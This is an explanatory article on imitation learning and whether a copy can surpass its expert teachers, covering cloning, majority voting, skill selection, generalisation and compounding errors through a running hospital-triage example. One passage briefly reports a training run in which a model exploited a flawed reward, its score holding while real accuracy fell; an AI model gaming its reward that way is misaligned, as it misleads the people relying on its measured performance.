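# Imitation of Human Experts as a Limit on AI Performance

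## Delegating a task by showing how it is done

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of a skilled person doing it. Engineers use it to train robot arms and driverless cars, and it is one stage in training the language models behind chatbots. It is useful because many skilled people find their work easier to do than to explain. But a system that only copies people may never become better than they are, and may pick up their habits without learning the reasons for them.

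The skilled party is usually called the expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents whose behaviour the system observes and imitates. The expert could be a single surgeon, a shift of nurses, or another computer program.

### A triage nurse as the expert

A triage nurse in an emergency department decides which patients a doctor sees first. In more than 70% of US emergency departments, the nurse uses the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (critically ill) to level 5 (least urgent), according to *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton et al., 2025). Suppose a hospital wants software to assign these levels and has several years of one nurse's decisions on file.

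Each entry in the file is a demonstration, which pairs a situation (the patient's age, complaint, pulse and blood pressure) with the action the nurse took (the level the nurse chose). The hospital wants to derive a policy from these demonstrations, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. The nurse has a policy too, though nobody has written it down. For a middle-aged man with back pain and slightly raised blood pressure, the nurse might choose level 3 seven times in ten and level 2 the other three.

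A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome or action is. The hospital could assign a reward of 1 to every patient treated in time and 0 to every other patient, but the file of demonstrations contains no such numbers.

Researchers have built systems much like this one. Agius, Cassar and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, hospital admission, and admitting ward*, used 653,546 visits to Malta's main public hospital to train a model to predict whether a patient had received high or low priority at triage. The model matched the recorded priority 75% of the time using only basic details and symptoms. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tried several kinds of model on similar records and described past triage decisions as "demonstrations of the implicit rules" of a hospital.

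### What the training formula contains

The simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy is behavioural cloning: adjust the policy until it gives high probability to the actions the expert took. Write $s_i$ for the situation in the $i$-th demonstration, $a_i$ for the expert's action, $N$ for the number of demonstrations, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable settings $\theta$. Training looks for the settings that maximise the average log-probability of the expert's actions:

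$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the objective in this form. Other authors minimise its negative, which is equivalent.

Suppose the nurse chose level 3 for the man with back pain on this visit. A policy that gave level 3 a probability of 0.9 scores log 0.9, or about −0.11. A policy that gave it only 0.1 scores about −2.30, so training favours the first. These scores would be the same even if the man had a tear in his aorta and needed a doctor at once, because the formula uses only the situation, the nurse's action and the probability the policy gave to that action. It doesn't use what happened to the patient afterwards, so the hospital would get the same policy if it deleted every outcome from its files before training.

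Under the same scoring, the best policy reproduces how often the nurse chooses each level, including any inconsistency, regardless of which level was medically right. If the nurse sends seven in ten such patients to level 3 and three in ten to level 2, a policy that gives those levels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores −0.61 on average. An even split scores −0.69, and a policy that gives level 3 a probability of 0.95 scores −0.93.

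This matters because nurses often assign the wrong level. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals and estimated that about a third of patients received the wrong level. Nurses correctly identified 66% of critically ill patients. Most errors were overestimates of urgency. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites American figures of 28.9% of visits rated too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. These estimates judge the level partly by the care the patient later needed, which the nurse could not have known when assigning it.

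Even so, the errors have consequences. In their 2025 study of 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions, Sax and colleagues found that nurses had rated more than a third of the patients as less urgent than they were. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, those rated too low waited about 118 minutes for blood-pressure medicine to be ordered, compared with 85 minutes for the rest. The rating made almost no difference for heart attack patients, because these departments recorded an electrocardiogram within minutes however urgent the nurse rated the case. An AI that faithfully copied these nurses would reproduce the ratings that were too low along with the good ones.

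### Learning from results instead

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's action with the system's own. The policy acts, someone or something scores the result with a reward $R$, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over situations and over the actions the policy itself chooses. The formula no longer depends on what the nurse would do, and it now depends on how the patient fared, provided the reward measures that. But the system has to try actions to learn which work. A triage policy that learned this way from scratch would assign levels more or less at random to real patients until it found out which ones suffered, and it is hard to imagine a hospital allowing that.

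A system can learn from past cases without copying the expert's decisions. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that three American emergency departments have used. It learns from past records to predict the patient's course: death in hospital or intensive care, emergency surgery, or admission. Fixed thresholds then turn those predictions into a recommended triage level, which the nurse may overrule. Cloning also learns from past records, but it leaves out the patient's outcome because it takes the expert's choice as the right answer.

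### The same procedure in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Developers collect questions with good written answers and train the model to give high probability to each token of each answer, so a 200-token answer serves as 200 small demonstrations. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, has the same objective as cloning, with different names for the variables.

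*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the parallel explicit by describing the source of the answers as an "expert policy". A language model can even be trained on the same triage task. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on nurses' decisions from 2014 to 2016 and tested it on patients from later years, where it chose the same level as the nurse 64% of the time. They warn that the nurses' labels are first assessments and prone to mistakes. Whether the expert supplies a number from 1 to 5 or a page of advice, the training formula has no term for whether it helped anyone.

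### Why people delegate this way

Imitation is popular despite this obvious gap, in large part because the alternatives are difficult. To program a task, someone has to state the rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which almost anyone can show but hardly anyone could write down. Triage presents the same problem on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues point out that triage protocols change over time, differ between hospitals and rarely exist as public text, so staff learn them on the job. A hospital may be able to pass on its practice only through its past decisions.

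Writing a reward is no easier. A hospital might choose admission as a sign that a patient was seriously ill, but staff decide whom to admit, and their decision may depend on how many beds are free. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning* treats both nurses' agreed ratings and outcome measures as stand-ins for a patient's true urgency, which nobody observes directly.

A poor reward can also do harm, because training will exploit whatever the reward fails to capture. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Demonstrations avoid this problem and reduce the need for trial and error. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of trial steps, while cloning learns directly from recorded demonstrations.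 Another option, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer from the demonstrations the reward the expert seems to pursue.

Teaching by demonstration assumes that the expert can do the task under the recording conditions, which is sometimes false. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), operators steered robots by remote control through three delicate jobs, including carrying a plate of small round tomatoes without spilling any. They succeeded at most once in ten attempts. But they could immediately say what was going wrong, such as the plate tilting too far or the grip shifting too suddenly, and software that blocked these movements raised their success rate to between 70% and 90%. For these jobs, describing failure was easier than demonstrating success, which is the opposite of the wet cup example.

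### The ceiling claim

If training rewards only agreement with the expert, it seems that a copy can at most reach the expert's level. Verma states outright that a model that imitates a demonstrator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". On this view, more demonstrations would not help, since they all come from the same source. Verma gives the example of a model trained on thousands of records of people searching the web, including many in which the person found the first results thin and searched again. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This example illustrates how a copy can fall short of its expert, but it is weaker evidence that no copy could surpass one.

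Others put the point more cautiously or reject it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitation is not generally meant to produce something better than the expert, which describes the method's aim but leaves open whether it might do so anyway. Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that an AI trained by imitation can outperform people.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, question what counts as the expert, because the formula for supervised fine-tuning does not specify where the demonstrations come from. They may be human answers, the output of a stronger model, or solutions that a program found by search and then checked. In the triage case, the hospital could discard every record in which the patient came to harm and train the model to imitate the rest. The formula would be the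 same, but the choice of records would have added information about outcomes. Anyone who claims that imitation imposes a ceiling therefore has to specify whose behaviour the demonstrations record and who selected them.

A claim that imitation limits AI performance must also specify when training stops. Even if imitation alone has a limit, a system that begins with imitation and goes on to reinforcement learning may not have it. Verma, who asserts that imitation has a limit, recommends training with imitation first and with rewards later.

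### Four senses of "exceed"

Disagreement about the ceiling is often disagreement about what the copy would have to do. Imagine ten nurses who choose the right level for 70% of patients on average, the best of them for 85%. A system trained on all their decisions could exceed them in any of these senses:

- It is better than the average expert. At 78% it would beat the typical nurse, and the hospital would gain something by using it, but the best nurse would still be ahead.
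- It is better than the best expert, which here means more than 85%.
- It is as good as the experts but faster or broader. It could rate a full waiting room in seconds, or work in fifty hospitals on the same night.
- It finds something no expert knows, say a combination of ordinary readings that precedes a collapse and that no nurse has ever noticed.

The ceiling claim rules out the second but is compatible with the first. Hardly anyone disputes the third, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list speed and the ability to handle far larger problems than the expert could as ordinary benefits of imitation. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two reinforcement learning researchers, have the fourth in mind in an argument reported in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They grant that imitation produces competence, but hold that some breakthroughs lie beyond what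 people have worked out so far.

"Better than the best expert" is also ambiguous, as Cunningham shows by comparing average errors. It can mean that a system beats the person who is best overall, or that it beats whoever is best on each separate question. Suppose one nurse is superb with children and another with chest pain. A system that copied each nurse in their own specialty could outscore both over a whole week without rating any patient better than the right nurse would have. It would then exceed the ceiling as Verma words it if "the demonstrator" means any one nurse, but not if it means the two nurses pooled.

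Detecting any of this requires a measure of success that is independent of the expert. The 75% that Agius and colleagues report is how often the model agreed with the recorded priority. A model would get a perfect score by matching the nurses every time, and would be marked wrong for spotting a heart attack that a nurse had missed. Cunningham finds the same flaw in many standard tests of AI, which treat human answers as the truth and so could not show that a system had surpassed the people who wrote them.

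## Proofs that a faithful copy cannot beat its best teacher, and the exceptions

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that a system that reproduces its experts exactly cannot outperform the best of them. The proof needs several assumptions. When one of them fails, a system trained only to imitate may be able to score higher than every expert in its data, which the paper calls "transcendence".

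### The proof

Suppose $k$ experts handle the same stream of situations. For each situation $x$, one expert, picked at random with equal chances, chooses an action $y$, which goes on file. Write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that expert $i$ takes action $y$ in situation $x$. Over many records, the frequency of each action approaches the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

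A learner that has unlimited records and can represent any policy learns exactly this average, just as the best copy of a single nurse reproduces that nurse's seven-to-three split.

Now let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for taking action $y$ in situation $x$, and score a policy $f$ by its expected reward:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

Every probability in this sum is multiplied by a fixed number, so the score is linear in the policy. Averaging several policies therefore averages their scores:

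$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't be larger than its largest member, so the copy can't beat the best expert.

In the earlier example, ten nurses choose the right level for 70% of patients on average, and the best of them does so for 85%. If they contribute equally to the training data, a perfect copy of all ten is right for exactly 70%. This is a lower limit than the ceiling claim sets, because the copy only matches the average nurse. It would match the best nurse only if all ten were equally good.

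The proof relies on these assumptions:

- All experts meet the same mix of situations and supply equal shares of the records for each.
- Every situation in the test had some chance of appearing in the training data.
- The learner has unlimited data and can fit any policy.
- The system acts by drawing from its learned probabilities without altering them.
- The system's earlier actions don't affect which situations it meets later. (They do in a game of chess, where a copy's small errors can lead it into positions its experts never faced.)

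### Turning the average into a majority vote

The assumption about how the system acts is the easiest to drop, because developers can change it after training. Language models have a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. In the usual formula, a system that has learned probabilities $q(y)$ chooses action $y$ with probability

$$\frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the learned probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the actions that were already more likely. A system that has learned probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two actions takes the more likely one 69% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$, 98% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$, and practically always as $\tau$ nears zero. This is called low-temperature sampling, or sharpening. Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but it has the same limit.

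At that limit, the system takes the action with the highest average probability across the experts, which amounts to a majority vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a system with a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if the majority vote does.

Suppose three nurses judge whether each patient needs a doctor immediately. Each nurse is right for 60% of patients, their mistakes are independent, and each would give the same answer if asked about the same patient again. All three are right for $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ of patients, and exactly two are right for $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 43.2\%$, so the majority is right for 64.8%.

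| Nurses who are right | Share of patients | Faithful copy is right | Sharpened copy is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 21.6% | always | always |
| Two | 43.2% | two times in three | always |
| One | 28.8% | one time in three | never |
| None | 6.4% | never | never |
| All patients | 100% | 60% | 64.8% |

Sharpening gains 14.4 percentage points from cases where two nurses are right and loses 9.6 from cases where only one is. With eleven such nurses, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet stated the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each have the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

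Independence is a strong assumption. If all eleven nurses make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as each nurse alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that people who never influence one another can still make the same errors, because they share evidence, training or methods. Nurses who learned the same rules and read the same monitors may well miss the same patients. The article also describes a more realistic theorem, in which even an enormous group is right only about as often as the shared evidence points to the right answer. Copying the majority vote of a million nurses would still give the wrong answer for a patient whose symptoms mislead most of them.

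Sharpening can also fall short when the experts differ in skill. Suppose one nurse is right about 85% of patients and two others about 60%, again with independent errors. Their majority vote is right for 76.8% of patients, so a sharpened copy would beat their average of 68.3% but not the best nurse.

Sharpening can work far better than these figures suggest if the mistakes are slips rather than fixed beliefs. Suppose a single nurse always knows the right answer but, through tiredness or distraction, gives the wrong one at random 40% of the time. In the records for every kind of patient, right answers then outnumber wrong ones by 60 to 40, and a sharpened copy is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who acts perfectly except for a fixed share of random choices, so a copy can surpass its only teacher. Real experts presumably have both slips and mistaken habits, and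 sharpening a copy of one expert removes only the slips.

Cunningham makes a related point about numerical answers. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120, they are off by 10 and 20, but the average of their guesses is off by only 5. A system that reports the average can beat both people, but one that picks one of their guesses at random can't.

### When most experts are wrong

The nurse described earlier sends seven in ten men with a certain kind of back pain to level 3 and the rest to level 2. A sharpened copy sends them all to level 3, which raises its accuracy on these men from 70% to 100% if level 3 is right, but lowers it from 30% to zero if level 2 is right. In the second case, all the men wait longer for a doctor than they should, whereas the faithful copy would have gotten three in ten of them seen sooner.

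The same thing happens with another way to sharpen, which is to sample many answers from a language model and take the most common one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this for a question with one right and one wrong answer. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the most common answer is right tends to 1 if the model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one, and to 0 if it is less likely.

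Choosing the most common answer often lowers accuracy on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small language models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 points. Agreement among the answers was a poor guide to whether the most common answer was right. On the questions where the answers agreed most, it was right only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other.

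Bahuguna tested the voting step alone and didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from. But anyone who sharpens a copy could see the same pattern. A hospital's system, for example, could become more accurate on average while getting worse at the unusual cases that most nurses miss. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that sharpening helps only when the model already tends to give good answers.

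A language model normally applies the temperature to one token at a time, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. If ten doctors write advice for the same patient, six might begin with "Rest" and each continue differently, while the other four all write the same text, beginning with "Call". The most common whole answer is then the one those four doctors share, but a model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Rest" and ends up with advice that only one doctor gave. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling*, one model scored 63.1% on a set of mathematics problems with ordinary low-temperature sampling and 70.6% with a method that approximates sharpening over whole answers. The method had no such advantage on graduate-level science questions.

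When there are more than two options, a sharpened copy is right whenever the right answer is the most common one, even if it falls short of a majority. Suppose five nurses each specialise in one kind of patient, always choose the right level for that kind, and guess among the five levels for everyone else. If the five kinds are equally common, each nurse is right 36% of the time. For any given patient, the average policy gives the right level a probability of 0.36 and each wrong level 0.16. The sharpened copy is therefore right for every patient, even though four of the five nurses are guessing each time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this.

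The example works because the guesses are scattered. If the other four nurses all hold the same mistaken belief about a type of patient, they outvote the specialist. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that people outside a field often do share misconceptions about it. They call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways for a copy to surpass its sources, both of which depend on differences in what the experts know.

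Denoising can make a copy better than its best expert, and more reliable than any of the experts on a given question. But the copy still chooses actions that at least one expert would sometimes take. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Experts who speak mostly about what they know

The proof assumes that every expert supplies an equal share of the records for each situation. In practice, lawyers write more about law than doctors do, and a hospital may send most children to the nurse who is best with children. A faithful copy then gives more weight to whoever supplied more of the records for that situation. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection", and it requires no sharpening.

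Suppose half the patients are children and half are adults with chest pain. Nurse A rates 90% of the children and 60% of the adults correctly, and nurse B does the reverse, so each is right 75% of the time overall. If each nurse rated half of each group, a faithful copy also scores 75%. If each nurse instead rated 80% of the group they are better at and 20% of the other, the copy scores $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 84\%$ on each group, so it beats both nurses. If those shares were reversed, the copy would score 66%, worse than either nurse.

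Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that any such success with two experts must meet. Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the share of the records of situation $x$ that come from expert $a$, and let $r_a(x)$ be that expert's expected reward there, with the same notation for $b$. In situation $x$ the copy earns

$$g(a \mid x)\,r_a(x) + g(b \mid x)\,r_b(x)$$

The two shares add up to one, so subtracting $r_a(x)$ leaves $g(b \mid x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))$. For the copy to beat expert $a$ overall, the average of this quantity over the test situations must be positive. In other words, $b$ must be better than $a$ at something and must supply a reasonable share of the records there. Beating $b$ requires the same with the letters swapped. Adding the two requirements gives their Theorem 2.1:

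$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_a(x) - r_b(x)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

On balance, each expert must supply more of the records for cases where that expert is better than the other. In the successful triage example, the expression equals $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. If the nurses share every kind of patient equally, the second bracket is always zero and the condition fails, so the original ceiling applies again.

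The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose nurse A is right 90% of the time with both groups, while nurse B is right 90% of the time with adults but only about 50% with children. With the same 80–20 split, the expression is still positive, at 0.12. But the copy scores 86% overall, below nurse A, because nurse B adds some wrong ratings of children and is no better than nurse A with adults.

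Even with selection, a faithful copy can't beat the right specialist on any one question, because its expected reward on that question is still a weighted average of the experts' rewards. Low-temperature sampling would help the copy catch up. In the example where the copy scored 84%, this sampling would make it give the specialist's answer whenever the nurses disagreed, and it would be right 90% of the time, provided each nurse judged the same patient consistently.

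The accuracy of a faithful copy therefore depends on who writes about each subject. Cunningham argues that language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about subjects they know. On some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the people who write the most may be the least accurate, and a faithful copy would then do worse than the average person. Cunningham gives astrology as an awkward case, because the people who answer questions about it are astrologers.

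An alternative is to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is in different situations and weight the demonstrations accordingly. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, built a method that learns these skill levels together with a policy from the demonstrations alone, without data on which actions earned rewards. They report that the resulting policy can outperform even the best demonstrator.

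### A student too simple to copy every mistake

The proof also assumes that the learner can reproduce anything its teacher does. If it can't, it may fail to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a patient's risk rises with age in a straight line, and an expert's estimates roughly follow that line but have bumps at certain ages. A learner that can only fit straight lines can't copy the bumps, and may end up closer to the truth than its teacher.

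Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on this gain. Measure the distance between two sets of estimates by their average squared difference. Then, under conditions that they set out,

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the distance between the student's estimates and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student fails to match the teacher by 4, the student's error is at most 6. The argument is geometrical. The student settles on the point within its range that is closest to the teacher. If the truth also lies within that range, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

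The result depends heavily on two conditions. The student must be able to represent the truth, and it must also be able to represent any blend of two functions it can represent. Under these conditions, the student improves on the teacher only by failing to copy it. If the teacher's mistake is to draw the whole line too steeply, the student can copy that mistake perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. Majority votes have a similar limitation, since they cancel scattered errors but not systematic ones.

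The original theorem covers numerical estimates, whereas cloning usually means choosing among actions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the loss function that cloning uses. This exception lets a copy of a single teacher exceed that teacher without any sharpening. It is less clear how much the exception explains about a large neural network, which can fit many of its teacher's quirks if it trains on them for long enough.

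### Combining what different experts know

The exceptions so far concern situations like those in the training data. The cloning formula scores a policy only on the situations in that data, so what the policy does elsewhere depends on how the learner generalises. A copy that generalises well might answer questions that no expert could. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization".

Suppose one nurse knows that a new pill contains a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Another has never heard of the pill but knows that beta blockers can keep the pulse from rising in a patient who is bleeding heavily. A model that imitates both nurses might conclude, if it had learned to combine facts, that a normal pulse is weak evidence against heavy bleeding in someone who takes this pill, which neither nurse could work out alone.

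Abreu and colleagues give an argument from simplicity for why imitation would teach a learner to combine facts from different experts. If three pills contain the same ingredient, and that ingredient has four effects, there are seven facts but twelve pairings of a pill with an effect. A learner could memorise the twelve pairings, or it could store the seven facts and a rule for chaining them. Both solutions fit the demonstrations perfectly, so they score equally well under the training formula. But if the learner tends towards the simpler solution, and the rule takes less space than five extra entries, it will store the facts and the rule. It can then apply the rule to facts that came from different experts.

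In general, the argument requires more distinct examples of chaining than there are separate facts, with enough extra examples to offset the complexity the rule adds. These examples must all come from experts who know both facts in the chain. If one nurse knew only what the pills contain and the other only what the ingredients do, neither would ever demonstrate a chain, and the argument would give no reason to expect one from the copy. The argument also assumes the preference for simplicity. In the experiments that accompany the theory, generalisation was harder to obtain than denoising or selection. It became easier when the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, because each step was then something at least one expert knew.

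Cunningham gives a numerical example. Suppose some quantity is 15 under normal conditions. One expert knows that flipping one switch lowers it to 9, and another knows that flipping a second switch lowers it to 11. Neither knows what happens when both are flipped. A system trained on both experts' answers can subtract 6 and 4 from 15 and predict 5. This prediction will be right if the effects add up, as they do in Cunningham's model, but may be wrong if the switches interact.

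Generalisation can therefore beat the best expert on a particular question, which selection can't do. Two nurses who compared notes could still have reached the conclusion about the pill themselves. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which means finding something that nobody knew even in pieces.

Cunningham does suggest how it might happen. Suppose a model trains on centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. It would miss the cycle if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, because it would answer as an astronomer would. But if asked to complete a record beginning "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", its best prediction might follow the cycle, because the records it learned from did. The model would then be imitating people's observations of the sky rather than their opinions about it, so the information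 would come from the world through the people who recorded it. As of 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model that had outperformed people in this way.

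## What a record of expert behaviour leaves out

A copy trained on a single expert often does worse than that expert, even when it has plenty of demonstrations and predicts the expert's actions accurately. One reason is that good experts seldom get into trouble, so their records contain few examples of recovering from it.

### How small mistakes grow

The proof that a faithful copy cannot beat its best teacher assumed that the system's actions don't affect which situations it meets later. This is roughly true of triage, since misjudging one patient barely changes who arrives next, but it isn't true of many other tasks. Suppose a hospital trains a copy on the records of a nurse who adjusts a drip every few minutes to keep a patient's blood pressure steady. A good nurse keeps the pressure close to normal, so nearly every recorded adjustment starts from a near-normal reading. If the copy once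 sets the drip too high, the next reading may be one that hardly appears in the records. The copy's next choice is then little better than a guess and may push the pressure further from normal.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's error rate, meaning how often it departs from the expert's action in situations that the expert meets. Then the copy $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

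$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see why, imagine the expert and the copy starting from the same situation and having the same luck. They stay together until the copy's first mistake, so up to then the copy meets only situations that the expert would meet. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error rate at step $t$, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. The error rate tells us nothing about what the copy does after that, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every step from $t$ to the end. Adding up the possibilities gives

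$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 10. If each mistake cost 1 and had no further effect, the extra cost would be only $T\varepsilon = 0.1$. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second.

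*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks reach this limit. For example, if all the copy's mistakes fall on the first step, it has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and staying wrong for all 100 steps, an average of 10 wrong steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the copy never recovers from one, the average is about 4.9. If it always recovers within a step or two, the average stays close to 0.1. The damage therefore depends heavily on how easily the task lets the copy recover.

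Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. They trained a program to steer from the screen image by copying a human player. More demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls, because the player's laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports three or four falls per lap and rules out the usual explanations, since the program was complex enough for the task and predicted the player's steering about as well on new images as on its training images.

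In the same paper's second experiment, the expert was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. almost perfectly. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration began from that position.

### Letting the copy make mistakes and asking the expert

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

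1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations, as in ordinary cloning.
2. Let the policy do the task, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. Add these labelled situations to the demonstrations, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

In a kart-racing experiment, the learned policy steered while an expert labelled the situations it encountered with the right steering. When the policy drifted toward the edge of the track, the expert's advice on what to do there was added to the training data. After five rounds of one lap each, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

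The theory behind DAgger replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the copy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Letting the copy act for one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step. Replacing the expert one step at a time, $T$ times over, gives

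$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

$\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches. If a wrong drip setting does at most 2 units of harm before a nurse can correct it, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.2 units. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. $\varepsilon'$ may also be larger than $\varepsilon$, because the copy has to learn what to do in a wider range of situations.

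DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and a place where mistakes are harmless. A hospital could use it with simulated patients but hardly with real ones. DAgger's guarantee only limits how far the copy falls below the expert, and gives no reason to expect the copy to do better.

### When plain cloning is enough

For years, researchers took the factor of $T^2$ as a basic weakness of cloning. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that it often isn't one. The 2010 bound takes the error rate as given, whereas they asked how many complete demonstrations a copy needs. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, summarise the result. The cloning formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the actions in a record, so maximising it fits whole runs of the task as well as single steps. Suppose the learner picks from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies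 that includes the expert's own, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. With $n$ demonstrations, the copy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most about

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. The length of the task does not appear.

Suppose there are 22,000 candidates, a number whose natural logarithm is about 10, and 10,000 demonstrations of a task that either succeeds or fails. Ignoring a constant factor, the copy then succeeds about 0.1 percentage points less often than the expert, whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand. This is consistent with the older bound because demonstrations of longer tasks contain more actions to learn from, so the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. If the copy departs from the expert in one out of 1,000 runs of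 100 steps each, its error rate per step is about 0.00001, and $T^2\varepsilon$ is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

If the expert's choices vary, the guarantee is weaker, and the shortfall shrinks with the square root of $n$. With the same figures, it would be about 3 percentage points. The result also assumes that the learner could in principle reproduce the expert exactly, which is often false.

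A language model picks from a fixed list of tokens, so it can match an expert's choice exactly. A robot may have to set a drip rate or a steering angle, which can take any value, so its copy of the expert's choice will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system would settle down when left alone.

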